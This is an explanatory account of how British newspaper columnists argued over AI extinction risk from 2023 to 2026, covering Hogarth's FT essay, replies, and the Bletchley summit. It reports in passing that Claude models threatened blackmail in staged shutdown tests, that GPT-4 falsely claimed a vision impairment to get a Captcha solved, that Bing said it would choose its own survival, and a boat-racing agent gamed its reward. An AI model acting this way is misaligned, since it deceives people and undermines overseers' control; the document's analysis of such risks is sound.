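# British newspaper columnists on the risk of human extinction from AI, 2023 to 2026

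## The newspapers, their columnists and the claim that AI could end humanity

Since spring 2023, opinion writers in British newspapers have argued over whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Computer scientists and philosophers had raised the possibility decades earlier, but it reached general readers in 2023. That May, the heads of leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction, and in November the British government held an international summit on AI safety.

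Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses control over its future. Catastrophic risk is broader still. It includes AI disasters that kill very many people or wreck institutions, even if humanity survives.

### Five newspapers

The Guardian is on the left, and its leader writers backed Labour at the 2024 general election (Ponsford, Tobitt and Maher, 2024, *General election 2024 endorsements*, Press Gazette). The Scott Trust owns Guardian Media Group, which owns the paper. All the paper's articles are free online, and it asks readers for donations (Tobitt, 2026, *Cost of online news rises 3%*).

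The Observer, a liberal Sunday paper, was the Guardian's sister title for 32 years, until Guardian Media Group sold it to Tortoise Media, a younger news company with a strong podcast business. The deal took effect in April 2025. Press Gazette's *Tortoise Observer deal signed and Lucy Rock named print editor* reports that the Scott Trust, which owns Guardian Media Group, took a 9% stake in Tortoise. The Guardian kept the archive of Observer journalism that had appeared on its website, according to Tobitt's *Observer growth 'on plan' says co-CEO nine months after Tortoise takeover*. Columns from 2023 and 2024 are therefore on the Guardian's free site, while the new Observer introduced a paywall in November 2025 and charges £16 a month.

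The Times, published by Rupert Murdoch's News UK, is slightly right of centre. In an older YouGov poll, *How left or right wing are UK's newspapers*, the public judged it the least right-wing of the right-wing papers. Its leader writers endorsed nobody in 2024. The Times and the Sunday Times together have about 676,000 paying digital subscribers (Ponsford, 2026, *Times close to 'cresting the hill'*).

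The Telegraph is the only newspaper to have endorsed the Conservatives at every general election since 1945, according to Tobitt and Maher (2024), in *General election 2024 press endorsements*. It had no settled owner for most of the period from 2023 to 2026. Lloyds bank took control in June 2023 to recover the Barclay family's debts, and the German group Axel Springer, which also publishes Politico, completed a £575m purchase only on 30 June 2026, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal*. A digital subscription costs £269 a year at full price, although new readers could get their first year for as little as £29.

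The Financial Times (FT) belongs to the Japanese company Nikkei (Media Reform Coalition, *Who Owns the UK Media?*, 2025). It is a business paper that favours free trade and private enterprise, and it had supported the Conservatives before it endorsed Labour in 2024. At £468 a year, it is the most expensive of the five papers.

Only 10% of people in Britain pay for online news, according to Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom* (2026), so a column in the Times or the FT mostly reaches people who already pay for the paper. Because of these prices, an outsider counting columns about AI will also tend to find more of the Guardian's than of the Telegraph's, however many each paper printed.

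### Columnists, guests, reviewers and leader writers

A columnist has a regular signed opinion slot. A guest essayist also signs the piece but has no regular slot, and often works in the field under discussion. A reviewer may spend most of a review reporting a book's argument without accepting it. An editorial, which British papers call a leader, gives the view of the paper and carries no individual's name. The FT's editorials run under the byline "The Editorial Board", according to listings on QOSHE, a site that collects columns.

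Even a leader, the closest thing a newspaper has to an opinion of its own, has less authority than its tone suggests. In *What, exactly, is the point of a leader column?*, Brown (2025), who has written leaders for every London broadsheet except the FT, likened the work to making a cryptocurrency, which has value only as long as people believe in it. A Guardian column about one of the paper's own misjudged leaders, preserved by News Sniffer as *How the Guardian is moving on from a misjudged editorial*, says that readers may take an editorial for an institutional view, but that it is "not necessarily a collective or representative one".

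Anyone who says "the FT warned" that AI could destroy humanity is probably referring to Ian Hogarth's essay of April 2023, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, from which Longreads (2023) quoted a line about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Hogarth was a guest writer. A repost at Today in the Markets preserves the essay's label, "The writer of this essay is an investor", and the essay says he was a small shareholder in Anthropic, one of the companies it discusses. The FT's editors judged the essay worth printing, which counts for something, but far less than a leader saying that the paper itself believed extinction was possible, written as "we" like its endorsement of Labour. Attributing the warning to the FT presents one investor's argument as the view of a newspaper that British readers rank among their most trusted news brands.

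Almost any columnist may write about AI once in a busy news week, so AI catastrophe counts as a recurring theme only if a writer has made it a main subject of at least three columns, spread over at least two calendar years. This is not a high bar for a weekly columnist, who writes about ninety columns in two years. It excludes a writer who produces four alarmed pieces in one autumn, and one who mentions killer robots in passing while writing about jobs. Catastrophe here has its wide sense, so a columnist who writes repeatedly about AI-designed plagues could qualify without ever arguing that everyone will die. Where a paywall hides most of a writer's output, failing to find three columns is weak evidence that they do not exist.

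### The argument in four steps

People who think AI could end humanity mostly rely on four linked claims. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, sets out three of them in plain language. It is useful partly because of its scepticism about the urgency.

**AI systems may come to exceed humans.** The usual argument starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans at most intellectual work, including AI research. Such a system could help to design a better system, which could design a better one still, and the result might be a superintelligence, far beyond the best humans at nearly everything. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. In July 2025, Brookings doubted that it was close. It cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up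 current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, and added that AI agents were not close to doing research at the level of an ordinary human technician. Progress since then has made the claim about agents out of date and the researchers' view of scaling look much less certain.

**AI systems may pursue goals that nobody intended.** Researchers do not know how to reliably make a system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, a problem they call alignment. Brookings gives the example of an AI agent that developers trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. They wanted it to win the race, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead. A tool that does exactly what its makers specified can still do something they never wanted. This is a reply to the common objection that software has no desires and only does what people tell it to, a premise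 Brookings accepts.

**Such systems could resist correction.** The argument against relying on an off-switch is that a system pursuing almost any goal will do worse at it once stopped, so avoiding shutdown becomes a useful intermediate step, even without fear or malice. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's illustration, a superintelligence given the task of making paper clips takes resources from everything else, foresees that people will try to stop it, and comes to treat them as a threat. There is some small-scale evidence of systems trying to avoid shutdown. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that in tests its Claude models sometimes threatened to reveal a person's extramarital affair to avoid being shut down. The company had staged the situation, so the result is evidence that the behaviour can arise, but not that a system could get away with it against people who were watching.

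**Competition discourages caution.** A company that suspected all this could slow down, but it expects its rivals not to, and the same is true of states. They therefore race each other, each going faster than it thinks safe. Hogarth's essay used Anthropic as its example. In 2021, 42% of the company's team worked on alignment, but Hogarth still considered it "locked in the same race".

The fourth claim differs from the others because it is about people and firms. It explains why nobody would stop in time if the machines were dangerous, but doesn't show that they are, so a reader can find it entirely convincing and still think superintelligence is a fantasy. The step from a system that resists correction to one that kills everyone also needs more support than it tends to get. Strictly, the first three claims lead only to humans losing control, which is an existential risk if the loss is permanent.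 Extinction requires a further assumption, for instance that the system pursues the resources people live on, or that it treats living people as a constant threat to its plans. The paper-clip story assumes both without arguing for them. The argument also gives no probability. "Could" covers both one chance in ten and one in a million, so two columnists who agree on every step may still disagree about whether the subject deserves a column.

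### Extinction and the other harms

Many columns treat extinction, unemployment, misuse and fake news as degrees of the same risk, although they have different causes. AI can put people out of work while functioning as its buyers hoped, and the people who lose their jobs can still vote on the issue. Disinformation can distort an election or, at worst, wreck institutions, which would make it a catastrophic risk in the sense above, but a society can recover from it. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions and a system that follows their instructions, whereas the extinction argument is about a system that does not follow human instructions.

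Misuse of AI and extinction risk overlap in one case, engineered disease. Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, included AI-designed bioweapons when he listed routes to large-scale disaster for a broadcaster in May 2023. A sufficiently bad engineered disease might kill everyone, even if no AI turned against people. The two risks still call for different remedies, because screening customers and guarding dangerous knowledge might stop a terrorist but would do little about a system whose own goals are wrong.

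Blurring the two also distorts the argument in both directions. An alarmed writer can treat solid evidence of deepfakes or lost jobs as evidence about extinction, and a dismissive one can refute the paper-clip machine scenario and leave the impression that there is no risk from a bioweapon either.

### The statement of May 2023 and the Bletchley summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign.

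The statement was deliberately short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted a preamble explaining that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. The brevity also committed signatories to very little. The sentence gives no mechanism, date, estimate of likelihood or policy, so someone who put the danger at one in a thousand could sign beside someone who expected extinction within the decade. For a columnist, the statement was good evidence that eminent people took extinction seriously, but it didn't help establish whether they were right. In the press release, Hendrycks tried to head off the complaint that extinction was a distraction by arguing that governments and industry should confront the future threat while also dealing with malicious use and misinformation.

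Five months later, on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government under Rishi Sunak held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. About 150 people attended, including ministers, heads of government, AI company executives, academics and campaigners, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a joint declaration.

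The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. It names two sources of danger, intentional misuse and unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The governments were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The second source is recognisably the worry about unintended goals. But the word "extinction" does not appear in the text, and "catastrophic" covers disasters that humanity survives. A writer would therefore overstate the case by citing Bletchley as proof that 28 governments accepted the extinction argument, or by saying that they ignored the problem of control.

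The summit's practical results were modest. Governments backed a scientific report on advanced AI led by Bengio, and some of them agreed with the companies on a plan for state-led testing of new models before release. Britain presented its new AI Safety Institute, which was to do some of that testing. Some participants wanted much more, including a rule that would presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, but the chair's summary left such ideas to later summits in South Korea and France. Participants also disagreed about priorities. Many wanted governments to tackle bias, false narratives and inequality as urgently as the dangers of future systems. Columnists disagreed over the same question when they judged the summit.

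## The Financial Times essay on "God-like AI" and the first alarmed columns, spring and summer 2023

British columnists began writing about the risk of extinction from AI about seven months before the summit. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing AI models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. More than 1,100 people signed the letter in the first few days, and over 27,000 had signed by 20 April. The letter warned about lost jobs and a flood of untruths as well as a threat to civilisation, so a columnist could respond to it at length and barely mention extinction.

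An FT piece from the week of the letter, available without a byline as the Irish Times' *Multiple red flags are not yet slowing the generative AI train* (2023), separated three strands in the alarm. The writer dismissed the first, the panic that greets almost any new technology. The second was commercial, since some of OpenAI's critics were rivals who would gain if it slowed down. The writer took most seriously the third, which came from experts who knew the latest work well and were worried by its speed and direction. The writer proposed independent institutions with the power to audit AI companies' algorithms and restrict their use, and mentioned extinction only as something critics fear. Two weeks later the FT printed an essay that was mostly about extinction.

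### Hogarth's essay of 13 April

Hogarth began his essay with a dinner at an AI researcher's flat in London that February. He asked a guest how far away AGI was, and the guest replied that it was possible "from now onwards". Hogarth went home and thought about his four-year-old, and his shock turned into anger that a few private companies were making decisions that could affect every life on Earth, with no democratic oversight.

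Hogarth was writing about his own circle. Since 2014 he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups in Europe and the United States, including Anthropic and the defence company Helsing, and he co-wrote an annual report on the state of the field. This gave him access that no columnist had, but also a financial interest, and it is hard to tell how this affected his views. A pause would have hurt many AI start-ups, while rules that favoured safety-minded laboratories might have made his Anthropic shares more valuable. He promised to stop investing in companies that contributed to the race and to keep backing those working on alignment, safety or narrowly useful AI. In June 2023 the British government appointed him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute.

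Hogarth defined "God-like AI" as a superintelligent computer that "learns and develops autonomously", understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He said that nobody had built one and that nobody could say when they would. He introduced the term to replace AGI because he thought a three-letter acronym didn't convey the stakes.

Because of this substitution, a reader can easily think the guest's "from now onwards" was about God-like AI. At the dinner Hogarth had asked about AGI, which is much less powerful. To get from AGI to God-like AI, he needed the argument that AI would improve itself, which he made only in his last paragraph, in two sentences.

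Ian Hogarth argued that AI capability was advancing faster than alignment. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown by a factor of one hundred million in ten years. In 2012 a single AGI start-up, DeepMind, received $23m in funding. By 2023 at least eight organisations had raised a combined $20bn. His 2021 survey of the leading laboratories had found fewer than 100 people working on alignment. They made up 2% of the staff at DeepMind and about 7% at OpenAI.

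The alignment numbers are shares of staff from 2021, and the $20bn is money raised by 2023, so the two cannot give a ratio of spending. They also don't show how many researchers the problem needs, and a hundred might be plenty if alignment turned out to be easy. Still, the imbalance is so large that better data would be unlikely to reverse it, and it supports Hogarth's more modest point that companies were putting most of their effort into making AI more capable.

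He also argued that existing alignment work was "mostly cosmetic". Researchers had trained GPT-4 to refuse certain harmful requests, but determined testers kept getting round the refusals, and the version without this training would still answer. As a sign of worse to come, he cited a safety test in which researchers prompted GPT-4 to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The researchers had set the task, so this is evidence that the model could deceive someone to complete a task, but not that it had aims of its own.

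Hogarth's best argument, which does not rely on these numbers, compares AI with the first nuclear test in 1945. Before the test, physicists on the project showed that it was almost impossible for the bomb to set fire to the atmosphere. Hogarth wrote that nobody could do the equivalent for a large AI model, because developers grow these systems more than they program them and cannot show in advance what the systems will do. Even a reader who thinks extinction very unlikely can accept this and want to know why companies were going ahead without the calculation.

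Hogarth was vaguer about how people would die. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic without producing by-products that are toxic or harm fish. The system devises a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The example illustrates a badly specified goal well, but it assumes that nobody checks the chemistry before releasing the catalyst, and Hogarth didn't explain why nobody would.

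Hogarth quoted the founders of the AI laboratories to show that they knew about the danger. Shane Legg of DeepMind had called AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011, and Sam Altman had described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". Hogarth concluded from his conversations with industry leaders that they kept racing because they believed success would be hugely good for humanity, because each had persuaded himself that the result would be better if his own organisation controlled it, and because they wanted a place in history. Many admitted in private that they had no way to slow down together, and Hogarth believed they would sincerely welcome government intervention.

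### What his remedies would do to the race

A small payoff table shows how well-meaning people could end up in this position. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Hogarth. Each of two laboratories can slow down or race. A laboratory values its own success at 10 and its rival's at 2. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 6 on average. A disaster is worth 0 to both and has a probability of 10% if both slow down, 30% if one races and 50% if both race.

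| Illustration | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 5.4, B 5.4 | A 1.4, B 7.0 |
| **A races** | A 7.0, B 1.4 | A 3.0, B 3.0 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (7.0 against 5.4) or races (3.0 against 1.4). B is in the same position, so both race and get 3.0 each. If both had slowed down, they would have got 5.4 each, with a far smaller chance of disaster.

This result depends on two of the assumptions. One is the gap between 10 and 2, which reflects the belief Hogarth described that the outcome will be better in one's own hands. A laboratory that was equally happy for its rival to win would have no reason to race. The other is that a disaster scores only 0. Racing gains a laboratory 1.6 points whatever its rival does, and adds 20 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If the laboratory scored disaster below −8, slowing down would be the better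 choice in both columns. So a chief executive who races while believing odds like these is treating everyone's death as a loss smaller than the gain from winning. More charitably, he may think his own speed adds little to the danger, since others will build the technology anyway.

Hogarth wanted legislators to question laboratory heads under oath about when they expected God-like AI, what security problems they had found in testing, and what evidence they had that they could align it. Independent experts would cross-examine them. Hearings alone would not change any number in the table, and they might even make matters worse if a company learned from the testimony that its rival was close. They would be useful as preparation for regulation, which Hogarth also supported. A penalty worth more than 1.6 points would make slowing down the better choice.

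His larger proposal was to turn the companies into something like Cern, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the world's largest particle physics laboratory. If the two laboratories shared the gains equally, whichever succeeded first, success would always be worth 6 to each. They would each get 5.4 if both slowed down, 4.2 if one raced and 3.0 if both did, so neither could gain by speeding up. But a laboratory outside the arrangement would still have the same reasons to race, and its competitors would be slower.

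Hogarth's answer to this was a thought experiment he called The Island, a highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks, where experts would try to build God-like AI. Building it anywhere else would be illegal, and nothing could leave until it was provably safe. He also urged governments to control access to the most advanced chips before the end of 2023, when laboratories expected to begin training much larger models. Both measures would make racing impossible or illegal, even for those who wanted to continue. But they would require agreement between governments, which were also in a race.

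Hogarth argued that China was unlikely to get ahead, because the Communist Party would not let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping and American sanctions kept the best chips out of Chinese hands. Chinese laboratories have not overtaken the American ones since, but they have come within months of them, so the fear of losing remains. Hogarth still expected the race to continue until a catastrophe, probably caused by someone misusing AI, woke up governments and the public.

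### Thornhill's reply and the two camps

The first substantial response in the FT came a week later, in *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age* (Thornhill, 2023). John Thornhill writes regularly about technology for the paper and founded Sifted, an FT-backed site about European start-ups. He called Hogarth's Cern proposal "a smart idea" but found it hard to imagine how anyone could set up such an agency quickly. He also agreed that it was "madness" to leave society's protection to profit-driven companies alone, even if AGI was only a remote possibility.

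Most of the column is about a quarrel among people worried about AI. Thornhill took his description of it from John Tasioulas, director of the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford. A "safety" crowd sees the technology as the source of the problem and looks for a technical solution. An "ethics" crowd wants people to view AI in a much wider social and economic setting, and cares about concentrated corporate power, inequality and polluted information. Thornhill put the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky at the far end of the safety crowd. Yudkowsky had written in Time that everyone on Earth would probably die and that governments should consider air strikes on rogue data centres. Thornhill thought this "hyperventilating". He advised policymakers to take both groups seriously, using existing law for the immediate harms and debating more radical measures for the distant ones.

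Hogarth fits neither camp very well. He shared the safety camp's fear, but he proposed hearings, treaties and a kind of public ownership, which concern who controls the technology. He had also written that present and future harms overlap and that governments should tackle both.

*Time is running out* (2023), a guest essay by Tasioulas and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt in the Sunday Times on 7 May, was the next piece to take sides. It began with a survey in which half of AI researchers gave a 10% risk of human extinction. Tasioulas and Shadbolt wrote that a cynic might ask why the researchers hadn't all left their jobs. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered the methods behind modern AI, had resigned from Google the previous week and said he was alarmed by the race between companies.

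The first of their six recommendations was nonetheless to resist the doom-mongers. They argued that AI experts are human, and therefore prone to gloom, to awe at powerful machines and to exaggerating the importance of their own field. They added that the experts disagree with each other about AGI, and that some had a poor record, having promised that self-driving cars would take over the streets. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so this example is somewhat weaker than it was. The point about human weakness is fair, but it doesn't help much in estimating the risk, because experts who play down the danger are human too, and many of them work for companies that sell AI.

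Tasioulas and Shadbolt then called for a surprisingly drastic measure, a global system of regulation comparable to nuclear arms control. They wrote that any state that slowed down for ethical reasons risked handing a "devastating advantage" to less scrupulous rivals. Democratic countries would first agree on guidelines, then find out how far they had to dilute them to bring in China. Domestically, they preferred to rely on ordinary legal principles, with users, makers or sellers responsible for an AI system's decisions. That seems sensible for a wrong medical diagnosis, but it does nothing about extinction, because no one would be left to bring a claim.

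Some readers thought the professors too relaxed. One commented beneath the article that if an asteroid big enough to cause mass extinction had a 10% chance of hitting Earth, humanity would be pulling together to find a solution. Another asked whether an AI had written the piece. The first reader found the weak point in the professors' argument. Tasioulas and Shadbolt gave reasons for thinking that 10% was too high, but even a 1% risk would justify much more than the guidelines they had in mind.

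The ethics camp had a less forgiving advocate in the FT. *We need to examine the beliefs of today's tech luminaries* introduced readers to the acronym Tescreal. The column's surviving copy identifies the writer only as "a science commentator", probably Anjana Ahuja. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics work, and Émile Torres, then a doctoral student in philosophy, had coined the acronym for a group of overlapping beliefs popular among wealthy backers of AI. These beliefs include transhumanism, which favours enhancing people through technology, and longtermism, which holds that duties to people not yet born can outweigh duties to the living. The columnist argued that people committed to a posthuman future would naturally prefer the public to worry about extinction than about biased algorithms, such as those that push black patients down the queue for medical treatment, and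 that talk of an apocalypse also let them pose as humanity's guardians.

This may help to explain who pays for research on extinction, but it doesn't show whether the research is right. It also fits Hogarth poorly, since he was a wealthy investor who wanted governments to take over companies in which he held shares. The two camps agreed more than the column's tone suggests, and on whether private companies should be building AGI, they were closer to each other than either was to OpenAI. The column reported that Gebru and Torres thought nobody could properly safety-test an all-purpose AGI, and that companies therefore should not build one. Hogarth had quoted Gebru making a similar point and noted that many alignment researchers agreed with her.

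### Wolf and Freedland on whether anyone could stop

Martin Wolf (2023), the FT's chief economics commentator, asked in *The threat and promise of artificial intelligence* on 10 May whether people might become obsolete, as horses did. Britain had 3.3 million horses in 1900 and has about a quarter as many today. Wolf did not mean that people would die out: "Unlike horses, people will not disappear," he wrote. "They have votes, too." He spent much of the column on jobs, and reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 18% of work worldwide, with the heaviest losses among educated office workers.

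Wolf was much gloomier about controlling AI. Regulators can test a drug because it has a known target and purpose, he argued, whereas AI could change almost everything, and no one can work out all the effects beforehand. Even if some countries agreed on what to forbid, they could not stop the others. As a precedent, he cited China's decision in 1433 to stop trying to project naval power, which did not prevent other countries from building navies and eventually defeating it. He compared humans to competing Doctor Faustuses, each ready to make almost any bargain for knowledge and power, and concluded that the AI revolution would roll on.

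Wolf was describing the top right corner of the table above, where one side slows down alone and gets the worst result. China's navy is a good example of that, but we can learn little from it about the case Hogarth had in mind, in which the rivals stop together and can check on each other.

Jonathan Freedland, a Guardian columnist who writes mainly about politics, took the opposite view on 26 May. His column also ran in the Guardian Weekly as *The chilling battle with AI*. It starts from a conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot that a technology writer had posted. The chatbot told the writer to obey it because it was smarter, and said that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would "probably choose my own". Freedland tried to calm himself by recalling that new technology often frightens people, and that AI had just helped scientists find an antibiotic that killed a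 lethal superbug. It didn't work, he wrote, because the people who knew AI best were the most afraid of it.

Freedland wrote that AI already threatened jobs and education. It could also destroy people's ability to tell what was true, as when a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon sent American shares down, and a dictator could use it to build killer robots. He then turned to AGI, which might develop goals of its own and set out to kill people who got in the way. To show how software could do this, he cited Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI confined to the internet could email a DNA sequence to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, and so build artificial life forms.

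The Bing transcript is weak evidence of an extinction risk, though it makes a vivid opening. Chatbots learn from human writing, which includes many stories about murderous computers, and Freedland himself suspected that this one had picked up its lines from B-movies. At most, the transcript shows that Microsoft had released a product whose behaviour it couldn't fully control, which is a small alignment failure and doesn't show that the machine wanted to survive.

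The argument therefore rests on the experts, and Freedland chose them selectively. He cited Hinton, Yudkowsky and the pause letter, which he attributed partly to "the people behind ChatGPT", although Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not signed it. Readers of Hogarth's essay would have known that experts were divided. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, Yoshua Bengio signed the letter and Yann LeCun mocked it. Hinton, whose view fell between theirs, thought extinction "not inconceivable". Freedland could have written, accurately and still alarmingly, that many of those who knew AI best were afraid.

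Freedland countered fatalism like Wolf's with cases in which people had acted together. Ethics laws had stopped scientists from cloning humans, treaties controlled chemical weapons, and after 1945 countries had rebuilt the international order around containing nuclear arms. These examples show that a technology can be held back. But private companies could not expect to make nearly as much money from any of the three as from AI, and the nuclear case is a grim model because the controls came after two cities had been destroyed.

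His remedies were more specific than those of most columnists. Besides a pause, he suggested that governments limit the computing power and data companies used to train their models, keep knowledge of biotechnology and nuclear weapons out of that data, and require every chatbot to disclose that it is a chatbot. Limits on computing power would directly restrict the race, and withholding biological knowledge would make Yudkowsky's route harder. The disclosure rule would help prevent fraud but would do little to stop an AI that was trying to kill everyone.

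### After the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement four days after Freedland's column. Two columnists noticed the same oddity in it but drew different conclusions.

In the Observer on 11 June, Kenan Malik's *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines* (2023) asked why people who believed their products were so dangerous kept spending billions of dollars on them. Malik answered that they did not quite believe it, and that presenting AI as super-powerful flattered its makers and helped their profits. He wrote that ChatGPT was good at cutting and pasting text but had "negligible understanding of the real world", and that AGI remained a long way off.

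Malik thought the real danger was what had happened to Randal Quran Reid, a young black man whom police in Georgia stopped in November 2022 on warrants for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The "credible source" cited in the warrants was a mistaken facial recognition match. Reid spent six days in jail while his family paid thousands of dollars to lawyers. Malik blamed the software less than the people involved, from those who built it to the officers who wouldn't question the result. He argued that fantasies about extinction encourage the habit of blaming machines for human decisions, which the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury calls "moral outsourcing".

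Reid's case is real, and Malik is persuasive about who was responsible for it. But he offered no evidence that fear of extinction made such cases more likely or harder to fix. His low opinion of the technology is also out of date, because AI systems have since become far more capable than he described. People can sincerely fear AI and still build it because, as Hogarth had already explained, they expect their rivals to build it if they don't.

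In *Don't blame us for AI's threat to humanity, we're just the technologists*, a satirical column for the FT's magazine, Robert Shrimsley mocked the executives for continuing to build a technology they said might kill everyone. He suggested they could try not pushing ahead with it. Eccentrics in potting sheds across England, he wrote, manage to work out by themselves that a machine which might burn the house down is perhaps not a great idea. He imagined the last seconds of humanity, in which the AI asks its makers why they carried on when they knew the risks, and they protest that they signed a statement.

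The joke has a serious side. Shrimsley understood the race, remarking that the people at Google couldn't let themselves be beaten by the people at Microsoft, but he refused to treat it as an excuse. On the numbers used earlier he has a point, since a company that took its own warning seriously enough would slow down whatever its rivals did.

His column also has the longer version of a quotation that other people shortened. Matt Clifford, who was setting up the prime minister's AI taskforce, had warned of catastrophic risk, saying that within two years AI models could pose threats that would "kill many humans, not all humans". By the time it reached the front page of The Times, the warning had become "two years to save the world", at least as Orlowski (2023) recalled it in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*

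### Columnists at the Times and the Telegraph

The FT is prominent in the record of these months partly because other websites copied so many of its columns. Columns in the Times and the Telegraph mostly stayed behind paywalls, and little of them can be recovered from elsewhere.

YouGov's *AI blessing or curse* reports that William Hague, the former foreign secretary, drew a parallel in his Times column with 1939, when Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt. A writer could use the comparison to argue for caution or for joining the race, because Einstein's letter warned that a terrible new bomb might be possible but also urged the American government to speed up its own research in case Germany built one first.

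Andrew Orlowski, a weekly columnist, had the clearest view at the Telegraph, though he set out his scepticism in the online magazine Spiked. *AI is not nearly as sophisticated as you think it is*, published in March 2023 before the pause letter, gave a political explanation for the excitement about AI. Orlowski wrote that politicians who could not control the borders or fix public services preferred to speculate about AI because it spared them from facing their own ineffectiveness. He added that the supposed AI revolution wasn't working very well.

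He made the case at greater length in December, looking back over the year. One of his examples was a parliamentary hearing that March, where the Conservative MP Katherine Fletcher had speculated about a computer that might decide to kill every cow on the planet. Orlowski observed that her supposedly invincible machine could apparently find new ways of copying itself but could not survive being unplugged. This is a fair criticism of the MP, but it doesn't address the argument about shutdown, which concerns a system capable enough to foresee being unplugged and act first to prevent it.

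Orlowski explained how such ideas had reached Westminster by saying that an "elite cult" had captured the government. He called it Tescreal, the label that Gebru and Torres had invented to criticise Silicon Valley for neglecting social injustice, and so turned a left-wing critique of AI companies into a right-wing critique of civil servants. He thought Britain's original policy had given existential risk the right amount of attention. The national AI strategy of September 2021 had covered it in three paragraphs on the last of 62 pages.

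## Columns around the Bletchley summit and through 2024

By autumn 2023, the danger that had filled three paragraphs at the end of the national AI strategy was the subject of an international summit. *Mind games* (Phillips, 2023), published in the Spectator the week before the Bletchley meeting, gave an insider's account of how the alarm had reached government. James W. Phillips was one of the "weirdos and misfits" whom Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had brought into Downing Street. He wrote that his team often spoke to researchers at AI companies, who believed they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was saying in public. Some were frightened. The researchers didn't know how to control their systems, which did things they could neither understand nor predict.

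Orlowski had a much lower opinion of such advisers. "The weirdos have captured Westminster," he wrote in his December essay for Spiked. He called speculation about killer AI "a bit like QAnon for posh people", a set of wild stories that raised the social standing of anyone who believed them. A Whitehall insider had told him that officials who questioned the stories would lose their careers.

Both men relied on private conversations that nobody else can check. Both may have reported them accurately, since researchers can be frightened while officials follow fashion. But if officials were following fashion, that is not evidence about whether the researchers had good reason to be afraid.

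### Verdicts on the summit

Sunak told the summit that AI could pose a risk "on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war", as The Week's *When Rishi met Elon* reported. Many commentators doubted that this was the right subject. The FT's leader writers welcomed a move "towards the mundane", in the words of *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a newsletter from Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI. In the leader's headline, they recommended focusing on "technocrats not terminators".

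The leader gave the paper's own view, unlike Hogarth's essay in April. But little of it is available outside the paywall, and a preference for technocrats is compatible with thinking AI very dangerous, since somebody has to run the safety tests.

A sceptical columnist at the Independent, which is outside the five papers, still reached a favourable verdict on the summit. In *Sunak risked looking like a doofus*, the writer doubted that killer robots would kill everyone and had seen ChatGPT do nothing more useful than write good pastiches. But Elon Musk had said that the probability of AI going bad was "not zero per cent", and the columnist thought this was enough to make it sensible for governments to keep up. An advantage of this argument is that nobody has to settle how capable AI will become. However, it would also justify a summit on almost any other disaster, because almost all of them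 have a probability above zero. To justify this summit, a writer needs some reason to think an AI disaster is likely enough to deserve a prime minister's time.

People who did fear extinction had the opposite complaint. *On the UK Summit*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, objected that the declaration had neglected existential risk and that Sunak had spoken less strongly than before. The post still counted the summit a success, because governments had promised two more and the leading laboratories had come under pressure to publish detailed safety policies. Calum Chace, who writes about the future of AI, was more enthusiastic in *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety deserves two and a half cheers*. He thought the summit's lasting achievement was to break a taboo, because political leaders had said in public that AI might be an existential risk.

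These two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because leaders said things in speeches that they left out of the declaration. A columnist who accused the summit of being obsessed with the end of the world therefore had a better case against Sunak's speeches than against the text 28 countries agreed.

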